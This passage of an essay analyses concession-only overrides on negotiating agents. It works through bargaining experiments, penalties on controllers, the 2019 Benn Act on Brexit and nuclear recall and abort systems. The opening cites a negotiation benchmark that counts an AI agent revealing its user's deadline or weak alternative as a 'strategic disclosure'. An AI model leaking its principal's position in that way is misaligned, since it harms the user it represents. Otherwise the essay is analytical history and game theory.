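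An agent can also give this information away. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts it as a "strategic disclosure" when an AI agent reveals its user's deadline, weak alternative or eagerness to reach a deal. If an agent revealed that its controllers would concede as much as 0.8, B could demand exactly that without risking a refusal.

People also ask for less than they could get. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play 16 rounds of bargaining over 12 euros, each with a different partner. One player proposed a division, and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

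In one version, the responder could first announce a minimum share and would automatically reject anything lower. The proposer could then either meet the demand or settle for 2 euros, which is much the same position as that of controllers who can only concede. A responder who cared only about money should therefore have demanded 10 euros. In another version, both players could commit themselves at the same time. Across the two versions, responders demanded about 6.4 euros on average, and none demanded 10.

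Inexperience does not fully explain this restraint, because responders' demands hardly rose over the 16 rounds when only they could commit. Proposers, who had the advantage in the ordinary game without commitments, made much more aggressive demands there, and seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more. Chlaß and Miettinen think that responders held back because people return fair treatment and dislike having much more freedom of choice than their partner. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), the published version, reports that nearly every pair in the later rounds with commitments reached an agreement, while many in the ordinary game still failed to.

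The experiment suggests that formal models exaggerate how far people raise their demands when both sides have similar ideas of fairness. It is weaker evidence about a purchasing manager whose job is to get the lowest price, or about machines. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, ran an online experiment in which 2,041 people in Britain each bargained with a computer program over a legal settlement. Participants knew that the program always made rational choices. They were surprisingly willing to accept offers that left them no better off than going to trial, which people seldom do when another person makes the offer. If people don't resent a greedy demand from a machine, the machine has less reason to moderate its demands.

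### Charging controllers for each override

Controllers could try to keep the other side from raising its demands by penalizing themselves for every override. A purchasing firm might promise to publish each override, cut the manager's bonus or pay a penalty to charity. In Dutta's model, if B's revoking cost is 4, raising A's from 0 to 4 increases A's smallest possible share from 0% to 44%. If both sides calculate correctly, A never incurs this cost, because their demands are compatible from the start.

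If someone miscalculates, a high revoking cost may stop the controllers from using the override. Suppose A's agent demands 50% and B mistakenly demands 65%, so the demands exceed the total by 0.15. If A's revoking cost is 1 per unit conceded, accepting the remaining 35% costs A's controllers 0.15 and leaves them with 0.20, which is better than deadlock. If the revoking cost is 4, accepting would cost them 0.60, more than the 0.35 they would receive, so they leave the agent alone and both sides get nothing.

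A smaller charge would avoid this deadlock, but it would also give the controllers less bargaining power. The charge influences B only because it would make the controllers prefer deadlock to some of B's possible demands. Risking deadlock may be reasonable in a dispute over a lost sale. But if a crash would cost nine times the sum in dispute, the controllers would pay any charge smaller than that to avoid it. B would know this, and would ask for less only if the charge were large enough to make the controllers choose the crash.

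A charge that only sometimes deters the controllers has the same effect as a less reliable override. Suppose the equipment works 99% of the time, but in one crisis in ten the controllers would rather risk a crash than pay the charge. The override reliability, q, is then 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. This is just below the threshold of 0.9 in the standard chicken example, so B would give way. Such a charge is as hard to get right as an override that engineers deliberately made less reliable.

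The effect of a charge also depends on who bears it. If pressing the button could end the manager's career, the manager might allow a deadlock that costs the firm far more than the concession would have. A fine on the firm avoids this conflict of interest, but the firm must not be able to waive it. If the money goes to a third party, the supplier can try to buy a release, as the seller of the house could. A real loss, such as a wasted production run, is harder to cancel, but it benefits nobody if the controllers have to incur it.

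Backing down may be less certain to damage the controllers' reputation than it seems. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the common assumption that leaders who compromise lose their constituents' respect, and tests ways to avoid that loss. Controllers who can present a concession as statesmanship lose less by backing down than their public statements suggest, and a well-informed counterparty will demand more. Political controllers may also have to make a concession they did not choose, as in Britain in 2019, when a law could force the prime minister to ask for more time in the Brexit negotiations.

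Even when people can choose their own cost of backing down, they often set it too low. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders announce a minimum acceptable offer and choose the cost of accepting less. Someone who announces a minimum of 5 with a cost of 3 would still gain 1 by accepting 4, so her commitment is only partly credible. With a cost of 5 or more, she would gain nothing by accepting any offer below her minimum. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

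When voluntary penalties are available, people may also draw conclusions about a party that declines to use one. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, some sellers could promise to pay an extra penalty to a research fund if the buyer refused their offer and won compensation at trial. Unlike a charge for using an override, this penalty was for failing to settle. Sellers with stronger cases made the promise more often, and buyers were more likely to accept offers that came with it. But when a seller could have made the promise and didn't, buyers sometimes rejected even generous offers, apparently because they took the omission as a sign of a weak case. If charges for overrides became common, suppliers might similarly conclude that a firm without one was ready to concede.

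Controllers could instead limit what the override can accept. In the earlier example, B demanded 0.5 because it knew that the controllers would always concede that much. If the button couldn't accept any demand above 0.3, and B knew this, B would ask for 0.3 because it would gain nothing by demanding more. The controllers would face no penalty for using the button. Schelling's board of directors set such a limit when it authorised an agent to pay at most $16,000.

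A rule against accepting offers that nobody has assessed could also help. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who selects a policy and a responder who approves or rejects it, sometimes without knowing enough to judge it. If the responder commits to rejecting proposals when she is uninformed, the proposer may choose more moderate policies. Without that commitment, her payoff can be close to 0 when the proposer has many policies available. In some examples the commitment benefits the proposer too, because he is no longer tempted to select policies that suit only himself. A purchasing firm could prevent the manager from accepting an offer until someone had compared it with market prices.

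Limits and checks of this kind still allow some deadlocks that a free override would prevent. If the controllers can't use the button to accept more than 0.3 and the supplier is an obstinate type that insists on 0.4, the two sides can't settle, even if the controllers would gladly pay the difference. A required price check could also delay an urgent concession until it was too late. Controllers would need to decide in advance which emergencies justify an exception, and the supplier would then have a reason to make its demand look like one.

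## Brexit in 2019: a law that could force the prime minister to ask for more time

On 3 September 2019 Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, told Parliament that he would never accept a bill that could force him to ask the European Union (EU) for more time. The bill became law six days later. Johnson was negotiating the terms on which Britain would leave the EU, and his main threat was to leave without a deal. The law gave a majority of MPs a way to make him back down, and the EU knew how it worked.

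### The standoff

British voters had chosen to leave the EU in a 2016 referendum. Under Article 50 of the EU's treaty, a departing country leaves on a set date, with or without an agreement, unless it and all the other members agree on a later one. Two extensions had already moved Britain's date to 31 October 2019.

In this game of Chicken, the crash was leaving the EU without an agreement, or "no deal". Hilary Benn, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, said in debate that the government's own planners expected long delays for lorries at Dover and less fresh food, and feared for the supply of medicines (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2019). The tax authority estimated that the new paperwork would cost businesses £15 billion a year (Khan, *Brexit update October 2019*, 2019). Jean-Claude Juncker, who led the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in an interview reported by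 BrexitCentral that no deal would be a disaster for both Britain and the continent.

The main dispute was over the Irish border. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, while the Republic of Ireland is in the EU. Everyone wanted to keep the border between them open, but once the UK left the EU's customs union and single market, somebody would have to check goods somewhere. Johnson's predecessor, Theresa May, had accepted a "backstop", a fallback that would keep Northern Ireland under many EU rules, and the whole UK in a customs union with the EU, until the two sides found something better. The House of Commons rejected her agreement three times.

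Johnson took office in July, promising to get rid of the backstop and to leave on 31 October "come what may". He could carry out the threat to leave by doing nothing, since Britain would leave automatically. In September he said he would rather "die in a ditch" than ask for another extension, according to The New World's *Seek an extension or resign, Hilary Benn tells Boris Johnson*.

In the terms used so far, Johnson was the agent, MPs were his controllers and the EU was the counterparty. Unlike a machine, Johnson had written his own orders and could change them.

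### What the Benn Act required

MPs who opposed no deal took control of the parliamentary timetable on 3 September and put the bill through all its Commons stages the next day (Institute for Government, *Benn Act / EU Withdrawal (No.2) Act*). The final vote was 327 to 299 (Vaz, 2019).

The *European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 2) Act 2019*, usually called the Benn Act, gave Johnson until 19 October to win Commons approval for either a deal or leaving without one. If he got neither, he had to write to the president of the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, and ask to delay Brexit until 31 January 2020. The Act supplied the text of the letter. If the leaders agreed to that date, Johnson had to accept it immediately. If they offered another date, he had to accept it within two days unless the Commons rejected it.

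Benn told MPs that he had chosen 19 October because it was the day after a European Council meeting. Johnson could still make a deal there, and could withdraw the request if the Commons approved a deal later in the month.

### How closely it fits a concession-only override

The Act could make Johnson seek and accept a delay, but it gave MPs no way to make him demand more from the EU. To that extent it was a concession-only override, though it differed from the purchasing manager's button in three ways.

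MPs could also have approved no deal, but only if a minister proposed it, so they could allow Johnson to hold firm but could not order him to. Benn expected the government to find such a vote "rather difficult" to win. Garner, in *The Benn-Burt Extension Act*, found a less obvious route. If the EU offered a date other than 31 January and the Commons rejected it, Johnson would be free to refuse an extension and leave without a deal. A Commons with a majority against no deal was unlikely to take either route, and the EU could see this too.

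A more important difference is that the manager's button settles the dispute, whereas the Act only postponed the risk of a no-deal exit and did not address the backstop. Steve Double, a Conservative MP, objected in the debate that Britain would be in the same position again a few weeks before the new deadline. Benn replied that someone who can jump off a cliff now or in three months should put it off.

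A counterparty has less reason to hold out for a delay than for everything it wants. Suppose the EU values getting its way on the border at 10, giving way at 0 and no deal at −10. If the Act would give the EU its way on the border, the EU should hold out whenever the Act is more than 50% likely to work. If the Act would bring only a delay, which the EU values at 2, the EU should hold out only if the Act is more than about 83% likely to work.

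Finally, the override needed the counterparty's help, because all 27 other EU governments had to grant the extension. The law professor Horst Eidenmüller described how a prime minister might exploit this in Oxford Law Blogs' *The Poisoned Brexit Extension Request*. He could send the required letter with a second one, saying that he would use the extra months only to finish the deal he had already proposed. EU leaders might then refuse, especially if they thought that no deal would hurt Britain much more than it hurt them. Eidenmüller saw nothing illegal in the tactic. It would have left the EU with the last clear chance to prevent the crash, although granting a delay is a much easier way to swerve than giving up the backstop.

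### The "surrender act" argument

Johnson argued that the EU had begun to shift its position because it could see he was determined to leave. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd September 2019* (2019), he said the bill would "destroy any chance of negotiation for a new deal" and let Brussels dictate the terms. He called it the "surrender Bill". In *My contribution to the debate on the European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 6)*, Redwood (2019) called the possibility of no deal "our only lever".

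Johnson's office made a fuller version of this argument, which Kirkup summarises in *If Boris does a Brexit deal*. The office's view was that, without a hard deadline, the EU could grant an extension and then hope for a second referendum or a new government that wanted closer ties.

In Verfassungsblog's *Boris Johnson’s Strategy of Assured Mutual Destruction* (2019), Emanuel Towfigh used the game of chicken to make the case for Johnson's tactics. The EU's terms were clearly better for Britain than no deal, so a threat to reject them was hard to believe. Johnson therefore had to look reckless enough to accept any punishment for refusing to request an extension. Towfigh interpreted Johnson's attempt to suspend Parliament for several weeks as part of this strategy, because it would have kept MPs from interfering. The Supreme Court overturned the suspension on 24 September. Schelling's negotiators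 were strong when a law stopped anyone from softening their instructions in time, whereas the law in Johnson's case required him to yield.

Benn answered that the threat had never been credible. May had spent nearly two years saying that no deal was better than a bad deal, and it had not worked. If the EU had never believed the threat, the Act did not weaken it. Benn also denied that the Act had made a deal harder to get. Forrest (2019) quotes him saying on 9 October that the Act's design gave the prime minister the opportunity to negotiate one.

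Kirkup's argument was different, and was more about Johnson's choices than the EU's. Johnson's main promise was to leave by 31 October, and some people in his office privately thought that missing the date would be the worst possible outcome for the Conservatives. Before the Act, he could keep the promise with or without a deal, but afterwards he probably needed a deal to keep it.

Eidenmüller's imaginary prime minister ranks his own proposal first, no deal second and a delay third. Suppose these are worth 10, 4 and 0 to him, and a deal with customs checks between Great Britain and Northern Ireland is worth 3. Without the Act, he rejects that deal, since no deal is worth 4. If the Act is certain to work, refusing leads to a delay worth 0, so he accepts. If the Act works with probability q, refusing is worth 4(1 − q), so he accepts once q is above 25%.

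The Act could therefore make an agreement more likely by weakening Johnson. It could also make one less likely, if the EU withheld compromises it would have made to avoid no deal. Kirkup noticed that Johnson's office talked only about the effect on the EU.

The journalist Tim Shipman concluded in *Out*, his history of the period, that the Act "probably ensured there was a deal", but one less favourable to Britain. David Frost, Johnson's chief negotiator, quotes this in The Critic's *The definitive Brexit book* (2025). He agrees that the Act did damage, but says there would have been a deal anyway.

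### From the Act to the October agreement

Johnson's prediction failed, because he reached a new deal 38 days after the Act became law.

The talks had hardly begun when MPs voted. Stefaan De Rynck, a close aide to the EU's chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, describes this period in his memoir, *Inside the Deal*. According to a summary of one chapter, *Boris Johnson meets Brexit reality* (2024), Johnson's team spent its first weeks trying to make the EU drop the backstop and changed its approach in mid-September. Frost then sent Barnier's team confidential papers, which contained little new but gave the two sides something to examine. In his speech to the Conservative conference soon afterwards, Johnson proposed that Northern Ireland should follow EU standards for manufactured goods.

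The change came within days of the Act, as Kirkup's argument would predict. But Frost says the team had always planned to run down the clock and leave the crucial discussions to the last few weeks, when it expected the EU to be ready to talk. That plan would have produced much the same timing.

The two sides had still not agreed on customs on 9 October, when Barnier told the European Parliament that they were "not really in a position" to find an agreement (Buchan 2019). According to De Rynck's account in RTÉ's *Johnson agreed checks on goods between Britain and NI, new book claims*, Johnson telephoned the Irish leader, Leo Varadkar, that day and said that Northern Ireland could stay in the UK's customs territory in law and in the EU's in practice. This "changed everything", De Rynck writes, because it removed the need for checks at or near the Irish border. Johnson and Varadkar met near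 Liverpool the next day, and the two sides announced a deal on 17 October.

Johnson brought his withdrawal agreement to the Commons on Saturday 19 October, in a sitting recorded in Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2019). If MPs had approved it, he would not have had to send the letter asking for an extension. But Britain could still have left without a deal on 31 October if Parliament had failed to pass the laws needed to put the agreement into effect. Oliver Letwin, another MP, proposed withholding approval until those laws had passed. Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Withdrawal) Acts* (2019) records Benn supporting this as "an insurance policy against no deal, by accident or by design". MPs passed Letwin's amendment, the request went to Brussels, and the EU agreed to extend the deadline to 31 January 2020.

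So MPs used their override to guard against an accident, after the agent had already reached a settlement. In the simple models, controllers who call off their agent lose the prize. But here the deal survived the extension, and the EU did not use the extra three months to reopen it.

### What each side gave up

| Issue | What Johnson's government sought | What the EU sought | The October agreement |
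|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Northern Ireland leaves the EU's customs area, with checks at sites around the island of Ireland | No customs border on the island | Northern Ireland stays in the UK's customs territory in law but the EU's in practice, with checks on trade with Great Britain |
| Rules for goods | At first, no duty to protect the all-island economy | Northern Ireland follows EU rules | Northern Ireland follows EU rules for goods, and the EU's court has a role in enforcing them |
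| Consent | The Northern Ireland Assembly can stop the arrangements from starting | No veto over an agreement that London has approved | The Assembly votes later on whether the arrangements continue |

Britain moved further on the border. EU experts thought its customs plan was unworkable and open to fraud, according to another chapter summary from De Rynck's book, *Johnson agrees to customs checks in the Irish Sea* (2024). Britain's consent proposal would have let either the unionist or the nationalist minority in the Assembly block the arrangements. De Rynck says that in the final hours Johnson also accepted customs declarations on goods going from Northern Ireland to Great Britain. Three weeks later, Johnson told businesses in Northern Ireland that they would face no forms or checks.

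The EU gave up the backstop, which it had said must stay, and accepted that the Northern Ireland Assembly could eventually end the arrangements that replaced it. But the new plan revived much of an EU proposal from early 2018. *Construction or demolition* (2020) reports that May said at the time that no UK prime minister could ever agree to it.

Whether Johnson did better than May depends on what one thinks Britain wanted. His deal removed the risk that Great Britain would stay in a customs union with the EU, which mattered greatly to his party, but it put a trade border inside the UK. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief strategist, may have seen that concession as temporary. He later wrote, in a post quoted by The New World, that he had intended to get Johnson to "ditch bits we didn't like" after the election. A concession is easier to make if one expects to take it back, and the EU did not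 expect that when it accepted the deal.

### Whether the EU changed its demands because of the Act

There is little sign that the Act led the EU to ask for more after 9 September than before. Tax Journal's *Revised Brexit deal changes and risks* found no change to the money Britain would pay on leaving or to citizens' rights, two obvious areas where the EU could have asked for more.

The EU kept its aims for the border but became more flexible about how to achieve them. PoliticsHome's *Michel Barnier 'not optimistic' about avoiding no-deal Brexit* reported that Barnier wrote at the start of September, before MPs voted, that the backstop was the "maximum flexibility" the EU could offer. In his later *Reply from Mr M Barnier to SoS Steve Barclay*, he told Johnson's Brexit secretary that the EU would consider any legally workable solution that met "all the objectives of the backstop".

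The Act could still have hurt Britain if the EU would have conceded more without it. The negotiators disagree about this. Frost writes that the Act "materially damaged our negotiating prospects". He told The Spectator Australia that Britain signed the Northern Ireland arrangements at a time when the Act was in force and the country needed a deal to leave. In UK in Changing Europe's interview *Stefaan De Rynck* (2022), De Rynck said that the Act, the suspension of Parliament and the court case had not made him think Britain was desperate for a deal. He writes in his book that anyone who expected the threat of no deal to make the EU abandon Ireland had "misread the EU".

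Both men have reasons to remember it this way. Frost negotiated an arrangement he later criticised, and the Act lets him blame others for it. De Rynck was defending the EU's record of steadiness, and his one-word answer is about how Britain looked to him, which is not quite the same as what the EU would have offered without the Act. Still, Frost's evidence is mostly about pressure on London, and he does not name any offer the EU withdrew or demand it added after the Act passed.

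The surviving evidence therefore fits Kirkup's account better than Johnson's. The Act probably made Johnson readier to compromise, while the EU kept asking for roughly what it had wanted before. The Act would still have hurt Britain somewhat in the negotiations, but by weakening Johnson's alternative to a deal.

### Other explanations for the outcome

Johnson might have compromised without the Act, because no deal would have done Britain so much harm. Officials in Northern Ireland expected "significant pressure" to agree new arrangements within days or weeks of a no-deal exit, according to a planning document quoted in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit Brief Newsletter*. As the MP Steve Brine said, if Britain left without an agreement on 31 October, it would have to seek one on 1 November. By then, the EU could expect Britain to be in a weaker bargaining position.

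It's also possible that the two sides were never playing chicken. If the EU preferred no deal to an unprotected border in its single market, it would have refused to give way however likely Johnson was to carry out his threat. In that case the Act could not have weakened the threat, though it could still have pushed Johnson towards a deal.

Johnson was also willing to accept obstacles to trade, which May had resisted. At an event described in Trinity College Dublin's *Trinity panel discussion examines Brexit negotiations*, De Rynck said he had found Johnson easier to negotiate with. Both Johnson and the Commission accepted that leaving the single market and customs union would create such obstacles. Once Johnson accepted them between Great Britain and Northern Ireland too, much of the problem that had defeated May went away.

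Nobody could be sure the Act would work. Johnson kept saying that he would not ask for an extension, and his foreign secretary promised to "test the law to the limit", as Garner noted. On 9 October a Scottish court put off deciding whether to force Johnson to comply, according to The Guardian's *Boris Johnson tells Tory MPs if Brexit delayed he would not fight* (2019). Even so, a source quoted in City AM's *Barnier says Brexit deal ‘very difficult’* said it was already "priced in" that Britain would not leave on 31 October.

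This doubt could have affected the two sides differently. In the worked examples, the Act changes the prime minister's choice once it is more than 25% likely to work, but changes the EU's only above 83%. The payoffs in these examples are invented, and others would give different thresholds. But the examples show how a law that many people expected Johnson to evade could have changed his choice without making the EU any tougher.

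The prospect of an election also gave Johnson a threat that the Act could not remove. On 8 October Cummings briefed the *Spectator* that if there was no deal, the Conservatives would fight an election on a promise to leave without further talks. Frost believes that this made people in the EU think more seriously and led Varadkar to make concessions. But within a day *The Guardian* reported that Johnson had told his own MPs he would not fight an election on a no-deal platform, and *City AM*'s source dismissed the briefing as "all electioneering". Johnson also made his customs offer to Varadkar before they met, so the threat cannot fully explain the breakthrough.

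This one negotiation can't show how much the Act changed the terms, because so many other causes were at work in the same six weeks. Johnson did reach a new agreement, so a visible power to call off a negotiator doesn't always prevent one. The case is much weaker evidence that such a power is harmless, since nobody can observe the deal Johnson would have made without it.

The override also depended on who sat in the Commons. Opposition parties had refused an early election while no deal was still possible on 31 October, but once the extension removed that danger, Johnson got his election. His advisers had thought that breaking his promise could destroy the party, yet he broke it and in December won the party's biggest majority since 1987. The revoking cost that had seemed large in October turned out to be small, perhaps because by then he had a deal to show voters and a Parliament to blame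 for the delay. Montgomery records in *The Professional* that Britain left on 31 January 2020.

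## Nuclear brinkmanship: recallable bombers and missiles that cannot be called back

Boris Johnson could have carried out his threat by doing nothing, but someone has to start a nuclear war, and a leader whose enemy can strike back would be choosing his own country's destruction. A threat to do that over Berlin or Cuba is hard to believe, yet nuclear powers have put heavy pressure on each other over both.

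Schelling's answer was that the outcome can be partly outside the leader's control, as with an override that might fail. Pauly and McDermott, writing in *International Security*, retell his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel. Each move endangers both, and the one who cares less about winning will ask to go back first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), he saw governments practising brinkmanship and defined it more clearly, but he neither named nor inspired it.

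The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American blockade created a risk that somebody would open fire. During the blockade, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a Soviet missile crew shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems gave several false alarms. According to Schelling's theory, these events put pressure on both leaders, and Khrushchev gave way because he was less willing than Kennedy to keep running the risk.

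### The price of one more round

Suppose a crisis takes place in rounds. Each round carries a 2% risk of disaster, and if nothing goes wrong, either side may then quit. The payoffs are the standard 10 for winning, 0 for losing and −90 for a crash.

Side B can quit now and get 0. If it stays for one more round, the 2% risk of a disaster that would lose it 90 lowers its expected payoff by 1.8. It has a 98% chance of reaching the point where side A might quit. If A quits at that point with probability h, the extra round has an expected payoff of 9.8h − 1.8 for B, so B does better by staying when h is above about 18%.

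The risk of disaster reaches 9.6% over five rounds, and after 35 rounds a disaster is more likely than not. If B knew from the start that A would quit after five rounds, staying would be worth only about 0.4. If A were going to take six rounds, B would do better to quit at once. But B doesn't know how long A will last, and once B has survived five rounds, the only risk that matters to its decision is the 2% in the next round. If it still thinks that A has a 20% chance of quitting, it will stay for a sixth round, and for a seventh. B can therefore end up running far more risk than the prize was worth without miscalculating at any step.

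### How an override encourages the other side to stay

An agent with orders to hold and no override never quits, so h is 0 and B should give up immediately. An override changes both numbers in B's calculation. The controllers may call the agent off in any round, which raises h. They may also be able to stop an accident before it becomes a disaster, for example by turning back an aircraft that has gone astray, which lowers the risk per round. If r is that risk, B should stay when

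h > 9r / (1 − r).

| Worked example: A's override | Chance that A quits in the round (h) | Risk of disaster (r) | Value to B of one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | −1.80 |
| Controllers seldom use it | 15% | 2% | −0.33 |
| Controllers use it more readily | 25% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Seldom used, but it halves the risk | 15% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Used more readily, and it halves the risk | 25% | 1% | 1.58 |

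Either change alone keeps B in the contest. In the fourth row the controllers are no more timid than in the second, but B stays because their engineers have made accidents less likely. A 10% risk per round would make B quit even if it were certain that A was about to give way. This is the same limit as in the single confrontation, where B held only if the override was more than 90% reliable.

A lower risk makes A bolder too. Suppose that, as in the war of attrition, each side quits at random, just often enough to keep the other indifferent between quitting and staying in. If the risk of disaster is 2% per round, each side quits about 18% of the time. In any round, the chances of disaster, of A quitting and of B quitting are then in the ratio 2 to 18 to 18, so about one crisis in 19 ends in disaster. If a safety device halves the risk to 1%, each side quits only 9% of the time. The ratio is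 then 1 to 9 to 9, so the crisis lasts twice as long and is just as likely to end in disaster.

Real leaders don't adjust their behaviour this finely, and a different equilibrium would give a different answer. But a device that makes each step of a crisis safer doesn't necessarily make the whole crisis safer by the same amount.

### Bombers that could turn back

Bombers suited this kind of contest better than missiles because a president could send them towards the Soviet Union and call them home again without having decided on war. The American Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles, kept part of its bomber force constantly in the air, in operations with names such as Chrome Dome and Giant Lance (Nuclear Threat Initiative). Nobody can recall or redirect a missile after launch, and missiles have no self-destruct mechanism for stopping a mistaken attack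 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

Critics of the airborne alert thought that keeping armed bombers in the air would cause accidents and provoke the Soviet Union. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, replied that a force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Leaders whose bombers are in the air don't have to react within minutes to an ambiguous warning, because a surprise attack could not destroy all their weapons on the ground. An enemy that knows this has less reason to fear a panicked first strike, so it can wait too. In the worked example, a force that can survive an attack lowers r for both sides.

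Schelling also foresaw a difficulty in ending a crisis. If both sides have put their forces on extraordinary alert, whichever relaxes first is exposed to the other, so he recommended thinking in advance about a timetable for relaxing together. Relaxing would be especially difficult for controllers with a concession-only override, because they could stand their forces down first but could not order them back on alert if the other side failed to follow.

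Even bombers could be recalled only up to a point. In theAnalysis.news' *Once Fired, There's No Calling a Nuke Back*, Daniel Ellsberg, who studied American nuclear planning before leaking the Pentagon Papers, said that once bombers had received an authenticated order to attack, nobody could send them an authenticated order to stop. According to the interviewer on The Real News Network, this was true even if the planes were hours from their targets.

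The order to attack therefore closed the override window well before the bombs fell, though apparently not to gain a bargaining advantage. Ellsberg remembered the reason as a fear that the Russians might learn the stop code and use it to halt the attack, but he thought this explanation came from the films or novels of the period. The arrangement could have strengthened an American threat only if Moscow knew about it. Ellsberg said that some people who saw *Dr. Strangelove* found it absurd that nobody could recall the bombers.

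### Frankel's proposal for destroying missiles in flight

Most safeguards on nuclear weapons work before launch. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons overseas with "permissive action links", electronic locks that open only with a closely held code. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes a cruder procedure, parking a truck on the lid of a missile silo. An American crew did this in 1984 when a fault suggested that the missile might be about to launch. The officer in charge later said there had been no real danger.

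Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted a safeguard that would still work after launch. He argued for one in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (Frankel, 1988) and worked out how it could be built in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990). Missiles with real warheads had no such safeguard, although range safety officers could already destroy a test missile that flew off course. One of these officers had blown up the boosters of the space shuttle *Challenger* by remote control after the shuttle broke apart.

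Frankel thought the two superpowers had already promised to do something about this. Under Article 2 of their 1971 Accidents Agreement, if a nuclear weapon is launched by accident or without authorisation, the country that owns it must "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. The owner cannot do either to a missile in flight without some means of reaching it, and nearly twenty years later the American government had deployed no such means. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and questioned former senior officials, but could not find any official study of the idea.

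In his design, satellites or sensors near the silos would detect a launch and alert a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send the missile a destruct code by satellite. The code would be a random 32-bit number matching one stored in the missile. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted message because a code-breaker who intercepts encrypted orders may learn to read later ones, whereas one random number gives no clue to the next. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 guesses, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million. The transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

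The country in the missile's path would also have to know that it was safe, or it might retaliate before the missile arrived. Frankel therefore rejected relying only on the cheapest method, disarming the warhead in flight. An ordinary explosion might not be convincing either, since someone could fake one and leave the warhead on course. He suggested detonating the warhead at very low power, far above the earth, where the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays. The problem of assurance is severe here because the enemy would have only minutes to decide whether to believe that the attack was over.

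The same people would have to control launching and aborting. Only those with the authority to order a launch can say which launches are unauthorised, so if they delegated that authority in a crisis, they would have to delegate the power to abort too. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders, who strongly opposed locks on their missiles, disliked his scheme somewhat less. A lock would stop a commander from firing, while the destruct system would leave the decision to him but let someone else reverse it.

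### How it would differ in peace and war

The obvious worry was that an enemy might obtain the codes and destroy missiles that their owner had meant to launch. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting some so that no single centre held a complete one. But he admitted that no general principle could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear there was no risk at all.

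So Frankel added a second signal, a "disable code". The destruct system would be active in peacetime and during a crisis. If the president made an irreversible decision to go to war, the control centre could send the disable code, and the missiles would no longer respond to destruct codes. Nobody could switch the system back on remotely. Any destruct codes the enemy had stolen would then be useless.

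This is in effect an override that its owners can throw away. They would keep it throughout a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is most likely, and discard it once they no longer wanted a way out. This resembles pulling off the steering wheel, except that the enemy would not automatically see it happen. Frankel intended the disable code as protection against sabotage. To use it as a commitment, the president would need a way to prove that the centre had sent it.

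### The recorded objection and the missing one

Military leaders' actual objection to recall and self-destruct mechanisms was the risk of sabotage. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Power said that any such mechanism would give an enemy agent with the right knowledge a way to "dud" the weapon. His command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might learn how to blow them all up in flight.

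Allen, a retired general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, think modern encryption has answered this objection. An American land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to reach Russia, and a radio signal could reach it for nearly all of that time, until hot gas surrounds the warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. They want the Pentagon to include an abort system in Sentinel, the programme to replace the country's land-based missiles. When they wrote, 34 years after Frankel, there was still no way to recall a missile.

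Power objected that an enemy could use the abort system without permission. A bargaining theorist would object that even an enemy with no access to the system might refuse to give way and wait for the missiles' owner to use it.

Nobody seems to have raised the second objection against recallable missiles. It does not appear in Power's remarks, Frankel's replies to his critics, or Allen and Levin's article. It may appear in a classified document, but Frankel found no official study, which suggests that it was not a prominent reason for rejecting the idea.

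Frankel argued that an abort system would make a threat to launch missiles more credible. Both superpowers had plans to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads could destroy their missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) published an extract from a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that called a "fire on warning" doctrine the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Frankel doubted that an enemy would believe such plans would be carried out, because leaders would have only a few minutes to decide whether the attack was real. With an abort system, they could launch immediately and use the missiles' flight time, about twenty minutes, to make sure. This would make them more likely to launch, so the threat would deter more.

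An example shows when Frankel would be right. Suppose leaders would launch on warning in one of every ten real attacks without an abort system, and in eight of every ten with it. If they lost their nerve and aborted half of those launches, their missiles would still arrive in four of every ten attacks. The abort system weakens the threat only if they would abort more than seven of every eight launches. That seems unlikely if the enemy's warheads are on the way, since the leaders would have little left to save by aborting.

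Leaders who launched missiles to force a concession from an enemy who had not attacked would badly want to abort, and the enemy would know it. Frankel briefly mentioned that a president might use the power to abort missiles to "play chicken", although he thought the previous forty years hardly made this realistic. He worried that leaders would become bolder, not that their enemies would, but the two worries are connected. If an abort system worked 98% of the time, a launch would look like another step with a 2% risk. The real risk would be higher, because an enemy that saw missiles coming might not wait for them to explode harmlessly in space.

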